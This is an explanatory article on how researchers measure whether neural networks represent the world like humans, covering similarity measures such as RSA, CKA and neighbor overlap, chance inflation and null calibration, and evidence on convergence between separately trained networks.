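# When Neural Networks Learn Representations Similar to Human Representations of the World

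## What does it mean for a network and a person to represent the world alike?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes mainly from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. As the network processes a picture or a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers, each of which is a representation of the input. The more similar the lists for two inputs are, the closer together those inputs are in the network's representation. People also treat some things as closer than others. Most people, for example, consider a fox more like a cat than like a starfish. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items alike. The systems compared can be two networks, a network and people's judgments, or a network and a brain.

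Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study whether two systems represent the world alike, often without much contact between fields. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, review the three fields and trace the oldest strand to John Locke, who considered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same color differently. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists have used people's judgments to map how similar things seem to them. In neuroscience, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a common way to relate brain recordings, behavior and computer models. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early attempt to study whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. Many of these papers use the term "representational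 alignment", which is different from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

The answer matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internals. A researcher who searches a network for the concept "animal" assumes that something in the network corresponds to it. If the network groups things roughly as people do, the researcher has a fair chance of finding it. But if the network groups things by properties people have no words for, the researcher may find nothing, or may find something that only partly matches the concept and mistake it for "animal".

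### From a picture to a point in space

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Li and colleagues used a typical early design for recognizing photographs, with eight layers of 96, 256, 384, 384, 256, 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. In the first five layers, a "unit" is a small filter that slides across the whole image. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories the network can assign to a photograph.

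All the activations in one layer form an activation vector. A layer of 4,096 units turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a single point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Distance in this space works much as it does on a sheet of paper. Language models similarly turn each word or piece of a word into a vector that changes from layer to layer. Because every layer has its own vector, a claim about how a network represents cats is always about a particular layer.

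Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The training procedure takes an example from the training data, measures how far the network's output is from a target, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times. The training objective is what the procedure improves, such as naming the right category for the photograph networks or, usually, predicting the next word for a language model. The objective applies only to the output. The way the middle layers arrange foxes and starfish is a by-product of getting the output right, so whether it resembles the human arrangement is an open question.

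### Comparing distances instead of units

Comparing two networks unit by unit fails because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two networks that start from different random weights will generally end up with their units in different orders, even if they learn the same things.

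Suppose that two tiny networks have two units each, and that three pictures produce these activations:

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Cat | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Starfish | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |

The networks differ when compared unit by unit. The first unit of A responds strongly to the fox, and the first unit of B does not respond to it at all. Yet the distances between the pictures are the same in both networks, with fox and cat 3 apart, cat and starfish 4, and fox and starfish 5. This is because B is A with its units swapped. Rotating the whole space would also preserve the distances, although it would mix all the units together.

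Real networks differ by more than the order of their units. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design from different random starts, and all four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of test photographs correctly. When the researchers paired each unit in one network with its best match in another, the correlations in the first layer ranged from near 1 to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. One explanation they offer is that a network might spread its response to human faces over six units where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner even though both networks represent the same information.

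The matching problem is worse when one of the systems is a brain, since there is no reason to expect any unit of a program to correspond to any particular neuron. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the way around it. The activity of a brain region is also a point in a space, with one dimension per neuron. For each system, researchers measure the distance between every pair of items and record the results in a table. The two tables have the same rows and columns because the items are the same, so researchers can compare them even if the systems have nothing else in common. However, the tables cover only the chosen items and discard any information about which units or neurons produced the distances.

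### Inferring the human arrangement from choices

Psychologists can't read an activation vector out of a person's mind, so they infer how the person's representations are arranged from behavior. In the odd-one-out task, a participant looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which pair the participant treats as most similar. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and vision models both pick the cake. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, also give a triplet on which they disagree: a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because background color and texture weigh more heavily in their representations.

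*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) derives a network's answer by computing how similar the activation vectors are for each of the three pairs, setting the most similar pair aside, and counting the remaining picture as the odd one out. Both networks in the table above would leave out the starfish. A network in which fox and starfish were the closest pair would leave out the cat. A network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its answer matches the human one, and random guessing would score one in three. The researchers also point out that, unlike rating similarity on a numerical scale, the odd-one-out task does not require participants to understand a scale in the same way, or even to be able to put a number on what they perceive.

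The largest body of such judgments uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects, including animals, food, tools and body parts. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues began collecting the judgments in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (2020). Hebart, Contier and colleagues extended the set to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people, recruited online, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023). The instructions asked participants to focus on the object and let them decide what makes something odd.

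Although this is a lot of data, it covers only a small fraction of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects. To fill the gaps, the 2023 team fitted a statistical model that gives each object 66 numbers, and adjusted the numbers until they predicted people's choices as well as possible. Many of the numbers are easy to interpret, such as how colorful the object is or how closely it relates to animals. Together they are about as close as anyone has come to a human activation vector for these objects, though they describe the group as a whole rather than any one person.

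People disagree about some triplets, which limits the accuracy of any network that gives one answer per triplet. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for a knife, a table and a candelabra. The 2020 team collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the maximum accuracy, called the noise ceiling, at 67.22%. Other estimates for the THINGS data range from 66.67% to 68.91%. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) gives the lower figure. With a ceiling in this range, an accuracy of 50% is about halfway between guessing and the best possible score.

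Carelessness doesn't explain all of the disagreement. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, the corresponding ceiling was 86.34%. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised the figure, which Hebart and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Even so, the gap suggests that individuals differ in fairly stable ways, and that "the human representation" is partly a product of averaging across people.

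### Arranging pictures on a screen

Another method, the arrangement task, collects more similarity judgments from each participant. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) have people drag pictures around a computer screen, placing similar ones closer together. Rating every pair among 100 pictures would take 4,950 separate judgments, whereas moving one picture changes its distance to all the others at once. However, a screen has only two dimensions, and mental similarity presumably has more. Participants therefore arrange the whole set first, then subsets, mostly of pictures they had placed close together. They spread each subset over the whole screen, and a program combines the arrangements into one table of distances. The image sets tend to be small. The two that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used for their comparisons with networks had 118 and 144 images, with 20 participants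 each.

Both tasks treat similarity as distance, and some psychologists and philosophers have long objected to this. Judgments of similarity shift with context, so a cat and a dog can seem more alike once a bird joins them. People may also judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea, while the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Kriegeskorte and Mur accept these findings but reply that a more flexible geometry can account for them, if the weight of each dimension may change with the task and with the other items in view. That defense seems reasonable, but it implies that there is no single human map, and that a network's score measures its match to the map that one particular task brought out.

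### Recording the brain

Brain recordings measure activity while a person or an animal looks at the pictures, with no need for a judgment. The main techniques differ in how precisely they locate activity in space and time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of seconds. It locates activity to within a few millimeters, in small cubes of tissue called voxels that each contain a great many neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head. It tracks events by the millisecond but locates them imprecisely. Electroencephalography (EEG) does much the same with electrical signals at the scalp. Electrodes in the brain can record individual neurons, but this requires surgery, and most such data on vision come from monkeys. Distance tables can be made from any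 of these recordings, so they allow comparisons between techniques and species. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used them to compare electrode recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing, with fMRI of the same region in humans.

The THINGS collection includes fMRI and MEG data. Three people saw 8,740 images of 720 objects over 12 fMRI sessions each. Four others saw 22,448 images, covering all 1,854 objects, during MEG recording with 272 channels. With so few participants, the researchers rely on the depth of each person's data and treat each person as a repeat of the experiment. Participants looked at the center of the screen and reported occasional artificial images, but were not asked to judge similarity.

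Hebart and colleagues compared these recordings with the odd-one-out judgments and found a match, mostly in the higher visual areas, as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture came up. The match between brain activity and judgments is only partial. In a comparison described by Kriegeskorte and Kievit, both the inferotemporal cortex and people's judgments separated animate things from inanimate ones, and faces from bodies. The judgments also separated human from nonhuman and man-made from natural, divisions that were not prominent in the brain data. Peterson (2018) also cites a finding that representations in the human inferotemporal cortex resemble those in a monkey's more than they resemble human psychological representations.

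### Three comparisons

The phrase "this network has human-like representations" can therefore mean at least two things, and people often support it with evidence for a third.

Comparing two networks gives the cleanest measurements, because researchers can read every activation in both without noise, as often as they like. But the comparison alone doesn't show whether either network represents the world as people do. For example, two networks could match each other perfectly while both placing the fox next to the starfish, which most people would not do.

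Comparing a network with human judgments comes closest to what most readers would mean by seeing things as people do. The human representation is inferred from choices pooled over many people, and their disagreement limits how closely a network can be shown to match it. The result of a comparison with brain activity depends on the region, the moment and the recording technique. A network might match an early visual area, which responds largely to simple features such as edges, without grouping objects the way people do when asked.

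### What similar representations leave open

Similar behavior does not guarantee similar representations. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave an image classifier the odd-one-out task and examined which properties drove each choice. In a sizable fraction of cases, the network and the humans made the same choice for different reasons, with people relying more on what the objects were and the network more on how they looked. The tapir, the sheep and the cake could be such a case. A person might pick the cake because the other two are animals, while the network might pick it because the other two are furry and brown, and only further triplets would reveal the difference. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues also note that closer representations do not always bring closer behavior. Behavior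 depends on how the rest of the system uses a representation as well as on the representation itself.

The claim that a network and a person use similar mechanisms is stronger still. A distance table records how far apart items are in a representation, but not the steps that produced those distances. VICE, one of the statistical models that psychologists fit to the THINGS judgments, is an extreme case. It matches about 64% of human choices, only a few points below the ceiling, so its representation is very human by this measure. But VICE cannot process pictures. It stores a list of numbers for each image in its training triplets and cannot make predictions about any other image.

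## How is similarity between representations measured, and what inflates it?

Two systems almost never arrange the same items in exactly the same way, so researchers need a numerical measure of how closely the arrangements match. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 of the many measures researchers have proposed. These measures differ in which mismatches they count, and some give high scores to unrelated systems. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it and what unrelated systems would score on it.

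### Five measures

Suppose two systems, A and B, process the same n items. Each system produces a table of activations with one row per item and one column per unit. The number of columns, d, is the width of the representation, and it may differ between the two systems.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two systems' tables of distances. If D lists the n(n − 1)/2 distances in A and E lists those in B, then

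RSA = correlation(D, E)

Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, so that only the order of the pairs from closest to farthest matters. Many brain studies measure distance as one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, instead of using straight-line distance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that this version of RSA is sensitive to rotation.

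Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities rather than distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The calculation begins by subtracting each unit's average over all the items. The similarity of two items is then the dot product of their activation vectors, which means multiplying the vectors unit by unit and adding up the results. This gives a table of similarities K for system A and a table L for system B, and the score is

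CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums cover every cell of the tables, including the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. This is the linear version of CKA, by far the most common. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the directions along which the items vary most.

Neighbor overlap uses only the closest items. If N(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in system A, and M(i) is the corresponding set in system B, then

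Neighbor overlap = average over all items of |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

The encoding score is the usual choice for brain data. Researchers fit a linear map that predicts brain responses from a network's activations, typically with a penalty on large weights, and then test it on items that they left out of the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(response − prediction)² / Σ(response − average response)²

Some studies instead report the correlation between responses and predictions. Unlike the other measures so far, the encoding score measures prediction in only one direction, from network to brain. A network that represents everything a brain region does can predict that region perfectly even if it also represents much else.

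Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter takes the front of network A, up to some layer, and the back of network B, and joins them with a small linear layer S. For an input x, the combined network computes

output = back of B(S × front of A(x))

Training changes only S. If the hybrid does B's task nearly as well as B itself, then A's layer contains the information that B's later layers use, in a form that a linear map can extract. Stitching works only for pairs of networks, because nobody can connect a brain region to a network's later layers in this way.

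Similarity measures differ in which changes to a representation do not affect the score. An invertible linear map, unlike a rotation, can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it shrinks none of them to zero.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Stretching that keeps the order of all distances | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances, ranked) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
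| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Counted |
| Neighbor overlap | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Counted |
| Encoding score | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Ignored for the network, counted for the brain |
| Stitching | Ignored | Ignored | Counted | Ignored |

The entries for the encoding score are exactly correct only when there is no penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the score depend somewhat on the scale of the network's activations.

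These differences can be large. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a distortion that preserves the order of all distances, so ranked RSA and neighbor overlap remain perfect. Yet CKA can fall close to zero if there are many more items than directions along which they vary. A CKA of exactly 1, however, means that ranked RSA and neighbor overlap are also perfect, because all distances match up to a common scale.

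### A worked example

Suppose system A places four items on a line, with a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a car at 5 and a truck at 7. System B places them at 0, 2, 3 and 9. Both systems put the items in the same order, but only B places the dog closer to the car than to the cat.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Car and truck | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
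| Dog and car | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dog and truck | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat and truck | 7 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

For ranked RSA, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 10. With six pairs, the standard formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 10)/(6 × 35), or 0.71.

CKA first subtracts each system's average, which puts the items at −3.25, −2.25, 1.75 and 3.75 in A, and at −3.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 5.5 in B. When each system has only one dimension, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which here is 34.5² / (32.75 × 45), or 0.81. A straight-line fit from A to B would also explain 81% of the variation in B on the items used for the fit.

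Neighbor overlap with k = 1 compares each item's single nearest neighbor in the two systems. The cat's nearest neighbor is the dog in both systems, and the truck's is the car in both. But the dog's nearest neighbor is the cat in A and the car in B, and the car's is the truck in A and the dog in B. The neighbors match for two of the four items, so the score is 0.50. Picking neighbors at random would give 0.33 on average, because each item has three possible neighbors.

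The two systems differ mainly in where they place the car, and each measure weights that difference differently. CKA gives most of the weight to items far from the center, and the truck alone contributes 20.6 of the 34.5 in the numerator before squaring. The car lies near the center of B, so its misplacement lowers CKA only slightly. Ranked RSA counts all six pairs equally, and the car causes most of the rank changes. Neighbor overlap penalizes the misplacement most because moving the car next to the dog changes the closest neighbor of both. None of these scores is wrong, but the 0.81 would mislead someone who wants to know whether both systems keep animals apart from vehicles. A single score also does not show which features two systems share, a limitation that Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*.

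### How much should a measure ignore?

Almost everyone agrees that a similarity measure for networks should ignore rotation, since reordering the units is a kind of rotation. There is more disagreement about whether it should ignore every invertible linear map. The argument for doing so is that the next layer can undo such a map. Multiplying the activations by a matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis, which researchers applied to networks before CKA, ignores all such maps.

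However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure of this kind gives the same score to every representation with at least as many units as there are items. With that many dimensions, a linear map can move the items into any arrangement, unless some items are exactly redundant. For a layer of 4,096 units, a researcher would need more than 4,096 pictures before the measure could distinguish one representation from another.

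"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that a similarity measure should account for how much representations vary in each direction. Networks that start from different random weights tend to develop similar large directions of variation, and a measure that ignores stretching gives these directions no more weight than the smallest ones. In the paper's experiments, centered kernel alignment (CKA) could identify which layers corresponded in separately trained networks, while canonical correlation analysis could not.

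The encoding score avoids the worst of this problem because a map that merely memorizes the training items will fail on new ones, but it's still a lenient test. Storrs and colleagues (2021) found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* that fitting the networks to the data improved their match to that part of the brain by 124%. This suggests that the networks had many of the right features in the wrong proportions. That is a minor flaw if the goal is only to predict brain activity, since a fit can correct it. But the proportions determine which items end up close together, so they matter a great deal to the claim that a network groups things as people do.

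### Wide representations look alike

A useful measure should give a score near zero when two systems are unrelated. CKA often does not. Murphy and colleagues use an approximate formula for the score of two tables of random numbers, and when both have the same width d, it reduces to

chance CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

Two unrelated layers of random numbers score about 0.5 when each has as many units as there are items, and about 0.89 when each has eight times as many. On 118 images, the size of one of the arrangement-task sets, two such layers with 4,096 units each would score about 0.97.

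When vectors have many random entries, any two of them are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is small compared with each vector's dot product with itself. The two similarity tables look alike only because both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else.

Real activations are not random numbers, and they usually vary along far fewer directions than there are units. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly shuffling which items go together:

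chance CKA = √(P × Q) / (n − 1)

Here P and Q are the effective dimensions of the two representations. The effective dimension is close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along a single direction, and it grows as the variation spreads over more directions. Two layers that each have an effective dimension of 20 would score about 0.17 by chance on 118 images, however many units they had. That is much lower than 0.97, but still high enough to be mistaken for real similarity.

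Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the problem affects real networks. They compared vision networks from the same families but with different widths, using the same 1,024 images. The CKA needed to rule out chance rose with the combined width of the two networks, with a correlation of 0.88. They also prove that if two representations share a real but partial signal and the number of items stays fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width increases, whatever the true value.

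Similarity scores for brain recordings are especially prone to inflation, since the recordings tend to have many measurements and few items. Murphy and colleagues used CKA to compare two vision networks with the fMRI and MEG recordings from the THINGS collection, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the brain data, so that the response to a fox might be paired with the picture of a starfish. For fMRI, the matched data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled data, and for MEG the scores were the same. CKA also rose from layer to layer with both matched and shuffled data, so a researcher who had skipped the shuffling might have concluded that later layers were more brain-like.

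One remedy is debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal. Its scores for unrelated systems average zero and can be slightly negative. In the same experiment, it gave zero for the shuffled data and the real MEG data, and a small positive score for the real fMRI data. Standard CKA had made both the fMRI and MEG data look like substantial matches.

Other measures are less affected by width. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near zero for unrelated representations at every width. For k neighbors and n items, the chance level of neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on width. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01.

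Neighbor overlap, however, depends on the number of items. The 10 nearest neighbors are the closest 4% of a set of 256 images but the closest 0.06% of a set of 16,384, so the comparison is much stricter in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues enlarged the set in this way for pairs of vision and language networks, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It stayed fairly stable when they increased the number of neighbors, k, in proportion to the number of images. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore comparable only if k is roughly the same fraction of each set.

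### The best of many layers

The second source of inflation is the search for matching layers. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. Even if the networks are unrelated, some pairs will score higher than others by luck, and the highest score will tend to rise with the number of pairs.

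Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs and σ describes how much chance scores fluctuate. This limit grows slowly, rising by only about a quarter when the number of pairs goes from 144 to 2,304. But deeper networks also tend to be wider, so their chance scores are often too high even before the search. A plot in which larger networks appear more similar could therefore reflect only their size.

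### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. Null calibration compares the score with what the same two systems would get if their items did not correspond. It has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity score s with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the items of one system, so that each item in the first system goes with a random item in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
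3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the threshold τ that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), for a measure whose maximum is 1. If s is below the threshold, the calibrated score is zero.

Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the two systems and leaves each one's own arrangement intact, including its width and effective dimension. If there was no correspondence to begin with, the real pairing is just another random pairing, with at most a 5% chance of beating the threshold, while a perfect match still scores 1.

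The four items in the worked example allow only 24 pairings, few enough to check them all. The real CKA of 0.81 is the highest of the 24, and the threshold is the next highest, 0.72, so the calibrated score is 0.32. For ranked RSA, the real score of 0.71 is also the highest, but the threshold is 0.54, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. Calibration therefore puts CKA below RSA, although its raw score was higher. The real neighbor overlap is 0.50, which is above the chance average of 0.33, but its calibrated score is zero because 16 of the 24 pairings give 0.50 and the other eight give zero. Four items are too few to draw conclusions from, but the example shows why one needs to know how far chance scores spread as well as their average.

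Researchers who report the best score among many layer pairs must also calibrate for the search. For each shuffle, they apply the same random pairing to every layer of the second network, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and record the highest. They then set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't work, because searching more pairs still tends to raise the best score. In simulations with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the uncorrected maximum rose with depth, while the maximum calibrated for the whole search stayed flat.

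The shuffling procedure assumes that any item could equally well have been paired with any other, which is false if the set contains, say, a dozen photographs of each object. The shuffling then has to account for these groups. Calibration also can't correct for a badly chosen set of images. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates that confounds can produce high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in quite different ways.

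Shi and colleagues raise a more specific objection to calibrating a maximum. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that really matches best. If one layer's effective dimension grows quickly with model size, the threshold can rise faster than the score, and calibration can reverse a trend instead of only removing an artifact. This happened when they compared the LLaMA-1 language models with vision networks. The correlation between model size and the best-layer CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. When they fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. These figures mean little because they come from only three sizes of LLaMA-1, but the objection is sound. It is relevant to the finding that calibration removes most of the apparent convergence in CKA between image and text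 networks but leaves the convergence in neighbor overlap. Fixing the layers in advance, or using debiased CKA, seems safer where possible.

### Different measures, different winners

Calibration corrects for chance, but researchers still have to choose a measure, and that choice can change which network appears most brain-like. Soni and colleagues (2024) reported that different measures rank models inconsistently. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a reason for their own study, *Only Brains Align with Brains*. They applied two measures to the same data, comparing 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 short video clips.

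Both measures ranked V-JEPA 2, a family of video networks, highest overall, but they disagreed about how well it matched the brain. By the encoding score, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did in almost every visual region. The networks did not reach that level under RSA, so someone who looked only at the encoding score might overestimate how similar they are to a human brain.

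Comparisons across many benchmarks show wider disagreement. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks vision networks by their combined results on many tests of similarity to primate brains and behavior. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 of its networks in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* and found that the average correlation between 69 measures was only 0.198. Odd-one-out accuracy correlated more strongly with similarity to an early visual area than with other behavioral measures. How "human-like" a network is on one test is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on another. The measures use different images, brain regions and tasks as well as different formulas, so the low correlation can't be attributed to the formulas alone.

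A network's rank also depends on how the test scores are combined. Brain-Score averages the neural and behavioral scores, and because the behavioral scores vary more, they largely determine the ranking. The two top-ranked networks were only 71st and 75th on the neural tests. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the original.

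Clipping extreme activations before measuring similarity can reverse which models appear more similar. Shi and colleagues compared middle-layer activations from vision networks and BLOOMZ, a family of language models. The larger language models were more similar to the vision networks with clipping, but the smaller ones were more similar without it. This reversal occurred with both CKA and neighbor overlap.

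There is no general cutoff for a good score either. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares several measures on recordings from monkeys and finds that what counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the dataset. The *ReSi* benchmark offers guidance by domain and type of network rather than recommending a single measure.

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing a measure for brain data by first comparing animals with each other. They look for the strictest set of mappings that can still accurately predict one animal's neural responses from another's, then use the same set to test networks. Stricter mappings would fail even between two real brains, and looser ones would miss differences that don't occur between real brains. The choice of measure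 therefore doesn't depend on which network it favors, but the method requires comparable recordings from several animals and doesn't carry over directly to human similarity judgments.

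## Do networks trained separately on the same kind of data end up alike?

Separately trained networks often end up partly alike, especially when both perform well on many tasks. Some of the early evidence came from stitching, a way of joining two networks that Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. As Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to one trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, perhaps because the first layers of most vision networks respond to simple edges.

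In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak extended the method to networks trained without human labels, and found that these closely matched networks trained with labels. They called the possibility that all successful networks represent the world in the same way the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. Moschella and colleagues later joined text networks without training a connecting layer. They described each input by its similarity to other inputs, which let the front of a network trained on English work with the back of one trained on French.

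### Are better networks more alike?

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision networks on 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if a network reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They grouped the networks by number of tasks solved and measured the average neighbor overlap within each group, using 10 neighbors and 1,000 photographs from Places-365. The networks that solved the most tasks resembled one another the most. Wide layers alone can't explain this trend, because width doesn't affect how much neighbor overlap to expect by chance.

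The choice of networks makes the trend harder to interpret. Sixty of the 78 are ResNets, a common design that slides small filters across the image. They were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent related inputs similarly and unrelated ones differently. Many of these 60 learned from synthetic images instead of photographs. A network trained without photographs is likely to do worse on the tasks and also to represent photographs unusually. The results therefore don't show whether competence matters apart from the training data.

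The trend also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, which they argue is too strict because it counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason to prefer neighbor overlap, but the finding then covers only which items are close together. Two competent networks may both place an orange near a lemon but differ in how far they place fruit from people.

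### Features that several networks share

Researchers can also look for individual features that two networks share. They often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as "striped" or "outdoors".

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from 24 models of text, images or both. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features and used between 32 and 128 of them for any one input. For each pair of models, the researchers searched for the one-to-one pairing of features that made the two dictionaries agree best. The resulting correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the average after shuffling the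 inputs. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show how close the match is.

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two senses in which the features of two systems can match. In the weaker sense, the features found in one system can be used to reconstruct the other's activations. In the stronger sense, each feature in one system has a counterpart in the other. In their experiments, autoencoders trained to achieve one kind of match did not reliably achieve the other.

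They also asked people to judge the matches. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one system and chose which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in the other. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features that scored well on both quality and matching as for features from autoencoders not trained to match. Shared features therefore depend on how researchers extract them as well as on the networks.

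### Translating without paired examples

If two networks arrange items in nearly the same way, it should be possible to match their points from the arrangements alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. For each pair of models, they trained a translator, vec2vec, on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so no passage appeared in both forms.

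Vec2vec learns to send vectors from both models into a shared space and out again. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network mistakes for real. The training also penalizes the translator if a vector changes on a round trip, or if the similarities among a batch of vectors change in translation, because the second network alone would not ensure that a passage about whales ends up near other passages about whales. Removing the penalty for changed similarities reduced accuracy from 91% to zero for one pair of models.

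To test the translator, they checked whether a translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to that model's vector for any other passage. The table gives the share of correct matches for four of the 20 combinations they tested. They compared each translated vector with 8,192 candidates for the encyclopedia passages and medical records, and with 800 for the tweets.

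| Translation | Encyclopedia passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to Granite | 95% | 94% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is weak evidence for convergence because Stella, GTE and E5 all build on an earlier language model, BERT, and their vectors matched at least 99% of the time on encyclopedia passages without translation. The other pairs are more informative because they matched essentially never without translation. With vec2vec, they matched on between 82% and 100% of the encyclopedia passages, which came from the same source as its training data.

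Jha and colleagues describe their medical-record results as further support for a universal structure, but accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different starting points. Medical records probably resemble one another more than encyclopedia passages do, which makes the task harder. Translations from GTR to E5 had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct vectors (1 is a perfect match), but only 1% were closest to the right record. A translation can evidently reach the right region of the space without preserving the finer arrangement within it.

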